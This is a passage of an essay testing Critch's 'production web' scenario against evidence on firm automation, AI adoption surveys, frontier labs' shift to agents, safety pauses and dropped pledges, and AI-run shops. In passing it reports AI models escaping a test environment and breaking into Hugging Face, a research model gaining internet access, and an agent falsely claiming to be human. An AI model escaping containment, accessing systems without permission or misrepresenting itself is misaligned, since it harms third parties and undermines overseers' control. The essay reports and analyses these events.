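The program first corrects past sales for days when the shelf was empty, because sales on those days understate demand. It then forecasts daily demand from the corrected history, the season and any planned discounts. Suppose it expects 40 packs a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies from day to day) of 12. Orders go out weekly and take two days to arrive, so today's order has to last until next week's order arrives, nine days from now. Expected demand over that time is 40 × 9 = 360 packs.

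A shop that held exactly 360 would run out about half the time, so the program adds a safety margin. If the days vary independently, the uncertainty grows with the square root of their number. For a 95 percent chance of not running out, and demand that follows a bell curve, the target is

target stock = 40 × 9 + 1.645 × 12 × √9 ≈ 419 packs.

The shop has 150 packs and none on the way, so it needs 269 more. Coffee comes in cases of 24, so the program rounds up to 12 cases, or 288 packs.

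The next step depends on the limits that the shop's managers have set. The program can send a routine order straight to the supplier, which is delegation level 3. It typically holds an unusual order for a person to approve, which is level 2. Unusual orders include those for a new product with no sales history and those several times the normal size. People also chose the 95 percent figure, and in doing so decided how much money to tie up in coffee. A buyer has usually settled the supplier and price beforehand.

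The formula is decades old and needs no AI. Machine learning improves the forecast, and better forecasts make companies more willing to stop checking the result. Amazon did this before Critch wrote. In Bloomberg's *Amazon's Clever Machines Are Moving From the Warehouse to Headquarters* (2018), Spencer Soper reported that algorithms had taken over forecasting and ordering from well-paid retail managers, under a program employees called "hands off the wheel". PYMNTS reports that forecasting and replenishment now run autonomously at Apparel Group too, though this could still mean that planners review some unusual orders.

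### Managers first or engineers first

Amazon's program is the best evidence for Version 1a. Software took over part of a manager's job there years before it could write decent code. Rostering tools have a similar history. If the test is only whose decisions software took over first, there is a good case that management came first.

But 1a describes a general tool that enters companies through management. Amazon's forecasting system could order coffee and do nothing else. General language models entered coding first. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, put its coding assistant Copilot on sale in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Coding has been well ahead of management since then.

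The same order appears inside OpenAI, where the same agents could do both kinds of work. In January 2026 the agents mostly produced code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Some teams had held regular office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell and one team stopped holding them. So the agents moved from writing code to running projects, and have barely started deciding which projects to run. That is close to the sequence in 1b, where the "manager assistant" comes late.

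OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models produce. This exaggerates the gap, because a program can take thousands of lines to write and a decision to cancel a product can take one. A small share of the tokens could in principle account for a large share of the decisions.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a direct test of ability by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI asked agents to devise their own improvement to how models learn, and compared it with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the technique's gains. These agents can write and run experiments, but this one test suggests they are much weaker at choosing which ones are worth running.

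Coding went first partly because the people who build language models are programmers and make tools for themselves. A test can also show within minutes whether code works, and an engineer can undo a bad change the same day, whereas the flaws in an expansion plan may take years to appear.

So 1b fits what happened better, with two corrections. Engineers haven't automated their jobs "almost entirely", as they do in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and there has been no wave of redundant chief technology officers. AI also moved into customer service about as early as engineering, though 1b includes customer service only as software that negotiates with customers and other firms. Klarna announced its two-thirds figure eight months before Google reached 25 percent. All this is weak evidence for or against Critch's claim about the process, since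 he expected the order not to matter.

### Verdicts on links 1 and 2

Link 1 has *appeared*. Any firm can now buy software that takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps and carries them out, and company figures such as Google's 75 percent reflect the results. Like the other early links, this one is weak evidence for the rest of the story.

Link 2 has *appeared in part*. Software does a large share of the coding and customer service at the companies that have automated them most, and much of the scheduling and restocking at some large retailers. But the link requires automation across many occupations, and McKinsey found that no more than a tenth of organizations use agents at scale in any one function. Whole jobs are also proving harder to automate than tasks. Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its own staff on 11 realistic pieces of their work, from designing graphics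 to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the answer in October 2026 as "not yet". The verdict would change to *appeared* if ordinary firms in fields such as accounting, insurance and freight started reporting figures like Google's and Klarna's.

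## Whether competition forces ordinary firms to automate

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies that don't automate "begin to fall behind", and others automate to avoid the same fate. Link 3 holds only if this happens to ordinary firms such as accountants, builders and shops.

When one of two accounting firms in a town starts preparing tax returns with AI, competition forces the other to follow only if three things happen in order. The software has to make returns cheaper or faster. Clients then have to switch firms because of the price or speed. Finally, losing those clients has to force the other firm to shrink, close or buy the software too.

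Testing each step would require different data. To measure the effect on costs, economists would compare firms' output per hour before and after they adopted AI, using similar firms without AI as a check. To track clients, they would need the sales or market shares of firms with and without AI in the same market. To explain the slower firm's reaction, they would need to know when it adopted AI and whether it had just lost business to an automated rival. The timing matters because the firm might have bought the software anyway to save money, in which case its automation wouldn't be evidence of a control loop.

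### How many firms use AI, and how heavily

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18 percent, so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable. On the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

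Large firms use AI much more than small ones. For *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison averaged the latest six rounds of the survey and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey had seemed to show AI use falling at large firms, which would have fit poorly with Critch's argument, but the dip didn't last. The next figures may be harder to interpret because an executive order has led the Bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026.

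Counting firms also understates the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues estimated that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 percent when they weighted each firm by its employment.

Other surveys give much higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card issuer with data only on its own customers. In Britain, AI use doubled from 16 to 32 percent in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real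 estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

A firm can count as a user in any of these surveys without depending on AI for much. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the UK government's 2025 survey, *AI Adoption Research*, about 30 percent of the staff at firms with AI were using it. Two thirds of those firms said people made significant checks or changes to its output, and only 2 percent said nobody checked it. Among firms that could estimate their 2024 spending on AI, the median was £2,000, which doesn't suggest that they needed AI to survive.

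American firms have also adopted AI at about the pace they planned. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent expected to use it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June matched this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and October's 24.6 percent was only slightly higher. If rivals had caught many firms by surprise, adoption would probably have run well ahead of the plans. (The firms may, of course, have seen the rivals coming.)

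### Whether AI makes firms more productive

Nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

Executives who do see a gain may be overestimating it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 750 executives, who perceived larger improvements than its researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to a delay before the extra output arrives. That's plausible, since a firm may need time to find customers for what it can now produce, but executives who have just paid for software are also inclined to think it works.

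Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't doesn't settle the matter. Yotzov and colleagues found AI more common at younger and more productive firms, but well-run firms might try new tools first. In British data for 2023, the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) found no difference in productivity between users and non-users. The findings may differ because few firms in 2023 had used these tools for long.

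National statistics don't show a large gain either. Economists at the Federal Reserve judged AI's effect on American productivity small so far and traced most of the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is a little more hopeful. He wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that he believed a small increase had begun but that the signs were "debatable and not large".

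Furman thinks this small average hides big differences between firms. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, Furman divided companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, with little to show for it yet. Most haven't really applied it. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how and are gaining a lot. This is one economist's rough estimate, but those firms are the first place to look for the production web's competitive pressure.

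### Whether customers and jobs have moved

To show that those firms are taking customers from slower ones, researchers would need sales data for both. The executive surveys can't supply it, because each firm answers only for itself, and an average doesn't show customers moving between firms. If one accounting firm gains 50 clients and its neighbor loses 50, average output hasn't changed. A survey of firms open today also misses any that have closed.

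The executives expect AI to raise their output by 0.8 percent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Together these roughly make up the 1.4 percent productivity gain, which suggests that they intend to use about half of it to produce more and half to employ fewer people. A 0.8 percent increase in output over three years isn't much of a threat to a rival.

Employment has barely changed either. The Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In winter 2025-26, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey, 95 percent of the small and medium-sized firms using AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, and 86 percent said job roles were the same, according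 to IT Brief UK.

Small firms mostly use general tools such as ChatGPT, which may be why so little has changed. About one in ten firms in the same survey had AI systems built for their own operations. In *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026) identify these systems, rather than AI use in general, as what matters for workforce change.

Carollo and colleagues do see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, though they call the overall picture small and mixed. Announcements of layoffs are weaker evidence. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that large technology companies were using AI as an excuse for cutting staff they had hired too freely during and after the pandemic. Even when a firm does replace people with AI, competition may not be the reason, since a firm with no close rivals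 can do the same to raise its profits.

### Whether firms adopt because their rivals do

The UK government asked 942 businesses that were using, planning or considering AI why they were interested, and they could give several reasons. The most common reason was efficiency or productivity, given by 65 percent. Only 12 percent mentioned competition, a category that included both firms hoping to get ahead of rivals and firms trying to keep up. Another 12 percent wanted to keep up with trends or technology in their industry.

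By contrast, in Tech.co's *Study*, a survey of more than 1,000 executives and managers, 58 percent of businesses using AI said they had started because of "pressure from competitors". But Tech.co asked where the pressure to use AI came from, and a manager who felt none would have had trouble answering. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap between 12 and 58 percent. ITPro reported that Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, found that almost a quarter of British leaders worried about rivals adopting it faster.

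The lower figure could still be too low, because an owner who has just lost a contract to a cheaper rival may well say "efficiency" when asked about AI. Fear of losing customers could also keep the loop going for a while, because a manager who expects to lose them will act before they leave. That fear would be hard to sustain for many years, though, if the firms that ignored it did just as well.

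In early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, three points more than businesses overall. Health care would be expected to lag if price competition were the main reason to adopt AI. Insurers and government programs set many of its prices in the United States, which limits how much a clinic can gain by undercutting its neighbors. Clinics have a lot of paperwork, so AI probably pays for itself there regardless of what competing clinics do. Rivalry may still drive adoption in other industries, but this example shows that a rising adoption rate is poor evidence for the control loop.

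A better test would compare firms that have equally good uses for AI, some with close rivals that adopted it early and some without. If the firms with early-adopting rivals adopted it sooner themselves, particularly after losing sales, competition would be the likely reason. Researchers would still have to rule out that a new product had suddenly become useful to everyone in the industry.

### How long an inefficient firm can last

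One reviewer doubted Critch's efficiency assumption because big companies move slowly and customers can be resistant, but expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such objections.

The first half of the objection fits the evidence well. In the UK government's survey, 71 percent of businesses said one reason they hadn't adopted AI was that they had identified no need for it. Fewer would presumably have said so if automated rivals had been taking their customers. Luu, in *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?*, disputes the popular belief that a company with a major inefficiency can't survive. One of the essay's examples is the argument that technology companies are too desperate for talent to discriminate against job applicants. It is the same mistake to conclude that firms must already be automating because they need to be efficient, since pressure to do something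 doesn't prove that it has happened.

A firm's profit margin largely determines how long it can hold out against automating. Suppose firms in an industry have costs of $90 for every $100 of sales, and half of those costs are wages. If one firm raises its output per worker by 1.4 percent, it saves about $0.60 and can pass on the whole saving by charging $99.40. A holdout that matches this price still earns $9.40 instead of $10, and could continue that way for decades. If costs are $98, as they might be in a low-margin business such as freight, the saving is about $0.70, and matching the price cut takes about a third of the holdout's $2 profit.

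Now suppose the gain is 20 percent, which Furman's top tenth might see. Wage costs per sale fall by a sixth. In the first industry this saves $7.50, so a holdout that matches the lower price keeps $2.50 per sale. In the second it saves about $8.20, so the holdout loses about $6 per sale and has to automate or close. (The 20 percent and the cost figures are only for illustration.) The pressure to automate hardly matters at today's average gain, but it could become overwhelming if ordinary firms caught up with the best ones, starting in low-margin industries. Critch's essay cites research suggesting that competition works differently from one industry to another. That research fits this arithmetic better than his stories do, because in the stories the software spreads to nearly every industry.

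The evidence on customers is more mixed. Consumer-facing firms were slower to adopt AI in the Chambers of Commerce survey, and Klarna went back to recruiting people after customer service quality suffered. But some business customers press firms to adopt. In interviews for the UK government, firms without AI often said that they took up new technology only when clients or their industry demanded it, and a London construction company said its own adoption was mostly led by clients with bigger budgets. Such demands are a kind of competitive pressure, even if no rival has adopted first.

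Electricity shows how slow the process can be. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that factory owners had arranged their machines around a large central engine that drove them through belts, so they had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electric power. Federal Reserve economists cited by Fortune (2025) said the productivity booms from electricity and computers took decades. Electric factories eventually replaced the old ones, which supports Critch's idea that the process finishes in the end, but the old ones lasted long enough to support the reviewer's view too.

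### Verdict on link 3

Link 3 has *not appeared* among ordinary firms. AI has been on sale to them for years and a quarter of American businesses use it, so a strong effect on competition should be visible by now. But nine in ten executives report no gain in productivity, and a firm that hasn't become cheaper or faster can't take customers from its rivals on price or speed. Many managers worry about their rivals, and some adopt AI for that reason, but the link requires firms to actually lose orders. The verdict could rise to *appeared in part* if sales figures from the firms with the largest gains showed slower competitors losing business in even a few industries.

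This is only weak evidence against Critch's claim about the process, because most firms that have held out haven't yet faced a competitor whose software does the same work for much less.

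## The frontier AI industry's shift to agents as a robust agent-agnostic process

Ordinary firms mostly haven't lost business to automated rivals yet. The companies that build AI models compete much more closely, and the leading ones all changed what they sell within about two years. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February 2026, it recalled that language models had been little more than chat interfaces in September 2023. By 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out many steps on their own.

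If competition drove the industry's shift to agents, the shift may be a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). In that case, the industry's direction should stay the same when a different frontier laboratory takes the lead. If one laboratory slows down, the others should continue while it hurries to catch up.

### Two years of releases

| Date | Company | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
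| October 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use (test version) | Reads screenshots, moves the cursor, clicks and types |
| October 2024 | Zhipu (China) | AutoGLM | Operates smartphone apps for the user |
| December 2024 | Google | Project Mariner (prototype) | Carries out tasks in a web browser |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | Fills in forms and places orders on websites |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code (preview) | Edits and tests software from a programmer's command line |
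| May 2025 | OpenAI | Codex | Works on several programming tasks in parallel |
| May 2025 | Google | Jules (public test version) | Fixes bugs while the programmer does something else |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2 | A freely downloadable model trained to use tools |
| October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Lets developers build agents that click and type |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Makes large gains in coding, cybersecurity and professional work |

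Five companies in two countries released an agent, or a model built for agents, within ten months. The early ones were clumsy, and Anthropic warned that its first version of computer use made many mistakes. By 2026 the worry was that agents kept going too long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that some OpenAI staff were using for very long tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. OpenAI withdrew access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

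### Whether it mattered who was in front

The lead in computer use changed hands at least twice, and every new leader went on building agents. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, Anthropic's best score in late 2024 was about 22 percent. OpenAI's Operator raised the record to 38 percent in January 2025, and by September Anthropic was ahead again with 61 percent. In coding, the lead was sometimes too small to mean much. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2025, two days after an Anthropic model had scored 74.5, and Anthropic passed it the next month. The companies ran these tests themselves under slightly different conditions, but that doesn't explain gaps as wide as those on OSWorld.

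The companies also differ in who owns and runs them. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, a nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI, Google earns most of its money from advertising, and Zhipu and Moonshot began as Chinese startups. If the outcome depended on who was in charge, at least one might have stayed with chat, but none did. They aren't five independent cases, though, because researchers move between companies and read each other's papers.

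The most striking exchange of roles came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic said it didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Both companies kept developing agents even as they switched roles, which is good evidence that the process is agent-agnostic.

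### When OpenAI slowed down

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own rules.

OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, which teaches it much of what makes it useful as an agent. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that engineers hadn't yet moved to more secure systems. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it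 monitored.

Anthropic didn't join the pause. Four days earlier it had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in its latest safety report. Axios observed that both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the pause.

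OpenAI looks like the straggler in Critch's restaurant example, but the pause was a mild test for two reasons: two weeks is very short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, and OpenAI paused training rather than sales, so customers could keep using its existing agents. The pause evidently hadn't driven many customers away. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that demand for Astra was so heavy a week after its release that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

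OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It did so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its leaders later said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", which is hard to check without figures for lost customers or delayed models. The company's plans stayed the same. On the second day of the pause it published OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, in which the first goal was still to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain involved.

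A six-month pause by the leading laboratory would be a much better test, because its rivals would have time to overtake it or slow down too, and its customers would have time to leave.

Laboratories compete for researchers as well as customers, and the competition for researchers favors slowing down, because some won't stay at a company they think is reckless. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had already left.

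### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", one that no one can solve by acting alone. It argues that if one laboratory paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic, a company inside the process, is making Critch's argument about robustness.

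Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in version 3.4, which took effect in July. So the company gave up its pledge because it expected pressure from careless rivals, before any had put it at a disadvantage. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the race sound more immediate. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

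Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. Anthropic had also found that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't confidently say the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for any one company. A laboratory with no rivals would still have had trouble with the tests and the security. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was about right that a newspaper's account, which attributed the change to competitive pressure, left a lot out but didn't seem wrong.

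The promises that replaced the pledge depend on competitors. If Anthropic clearly has the lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it shows that it has contained catastrophic risk or no longer believes the lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is the kind of race the companies in the production web stories are in.

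OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility. At the Critical level, its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while a model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two companies with different owners and leaders therefore made their safety rules depend partly on what rivals do, which is stronger evidence of a shared pressure than the similarity of their products.

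Critics have mostly blamed the companies. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the dropped pledge. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, had already accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought the company was trying its best. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

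These criticisms may be fair even if the process is a RAAP, because Critch's agent-focused and agent-agnostic accounts are compatible. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would presumably buy agents from OpenAI or Google.

### Explanations other than competition

Companies can move in the same direction because they have made the same discovery. Anthropic and Zhipu released their first agents in the same month, so neither had time to copy the other. Once models could follow long instructions and learn from tasks with checkable answers, agents were an obvious next product for any laboratory. This shared technology probably best explains why the whole industry turned to agents at about the same time. It explains the competitor clauses less well, because a shared discovery doesn't make it harmful for a company to wait.

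Customers also wanted agents, as the rush for Astra showed, and even a monopoly would sell a product in such demand. But demand is hard to separate from competition, because Critch's control loop works through customers who go elsewhere. Competition would make a difference if a laboratory withheld a new agent for a year, because many of its customers would leave for rivals instead of having to wait.

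It is also possible that a few executives simply chose this path and could choose another, though they tend to deny it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, found the same view more widely among AI executives and researchers, many of whom were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

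Such statements are weak evidence, because an executive who wants to go faster can also say that competitors leave no choice. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, remarked that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. The companies' conduct suggests that they do have some choice. OpenAI paused twice and still had more customers than it could serve. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025 and judged the cost reasonable.

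Governments also add pressure. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The fear is of losing power rather than sales, so it would remain even if American laboratories stopped competing for customers. It resembles the arms race in Critch's flash war stories more than the market in the production web.

Shared technology and demand can explain most of the shift to agents. Competition is more convincing as an explanation of why laboratories find it hard to stop for long, and rivalry between countries also contributes to that difficulty.

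### Limits the laboratories might agree on

OpenAI has started to build delays into its own process. On 28 September, during its second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI said it aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

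These reviews show that competition hasn't forced OpenAI to remove every check. But OpenAI writes the rules and conducts the reviews, and it can change both, as Anthropic did with its own in February.

Agreed limits would address the fear of falling behind more directly. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. He also accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

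OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power, and does not propose to end it. This is close to Critch's remedy, which is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

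loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 1/6, the perplexity falls to 6. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that laboratories agree not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

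OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Anthropic followed its rival's example instead of exploiting the disclosure. Both companies gave up little, but a process that nobody inside could influence would rarely produce such exchanges.

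Kaplan also explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and doesn't depend on the RL that comes afterward. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable with more RL. This matters especially for agents, which learn much of their coding and tool use in RL. Loss wouldn't have reflected the training that OpenAI stopped in August. Pachocki's proposal allows for the other measurements that laboratories would need alongside loss.

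The proposal has larger gaps. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to a laboratory that didn't.

A limit binds only if a laboratory obeys it even when doing so loses it money. The most convincing evidence would be a laboratory finishing a model that exceeded the limit, then withholding it for months while a rival sold something similar. Outsiders could recognize this only if the laboratories had published the limit in advance and let someone else measure their models. If laboratories that hadn't signed, perhaps in China, took the signers' customers and the signers still kept to the limit, that would be strong evidence against a locked-in process. If the signers raised the limit as soon as they reached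 it, that would favor Critch's account.

### Verdict on link 3 for AI laboratories

Link 3 has *appeared in part* in this industry, though ordinary firms have shown nothing comparable. Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause because it expected less careful rivals to overtake it, and OpenAI reported that even a pause of less than two weeks put it at a disadvantage.

The verdict would be less generous if it depended on sales alone, because the link requires companies that hold back to lose orders, and no leading laboratory has held back from agents long enough to test this. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require them to publish detailed accounts. If one of them then paused for several months and its revenue moved to the other, the verdict would become *appeared*.

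## Businesses run from end to end by AI

Frontier laboratories sell their agents mostly to firms that people run, where an employee can reject the agent's work. Link 4 (companies without human decision-makers) requires software that sets prices, buys, sells and hires without human approval. Most of the public evidence on such software comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models by having them run businesses, and from a smaller company, Bottleneck Labs.

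### How such a business is built

A language model on its own only responds to messages, so the builders put it inside a program that calls it repeatedly. On each call, the program shows the model its goal, its notes and anything new, such as an email or a payment. The model picks a tool, and the program runs that tool and returns the result. Because the model can read only a limited amount at once, anything it will need next month has to go into notes or a database that it can search.

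Larger businesses divide the work among several agents. In Andon Labs' shops, a lead agent acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The agents have email, a browser and a bank card. People do the physical work, and a person or company has to sign anything that needs a legal signature, such as a lease.

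The early versions needed people for more than that. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the agents made all the business decisions, but the company charged them a fee for help with ordering and restocking.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the best-known of these businesses, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, which Anthropic revealed in June 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius ran the shop and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

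The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

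Giving Claudius a boss helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for every one it denied, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This is a problem for any company made up of agents, because a manager won't catch many of its staff's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

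Claudius never had direct access to a payment system and had to check with a person before every purchase, which is delegation level 2. People also kept it out of bad deals. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

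For its next experiment, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The company gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, a credit card and web access, and instructed it to set up a profitable shop there. Andon Market opened in April 2026. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna runs nearly everything, including hiring, pricing and dealing with suppliers. Luna's choice of stock is unusual. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) mentions four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, and says there are no price tags. Customers buy items by picking up a phone and telling Luna what they want.

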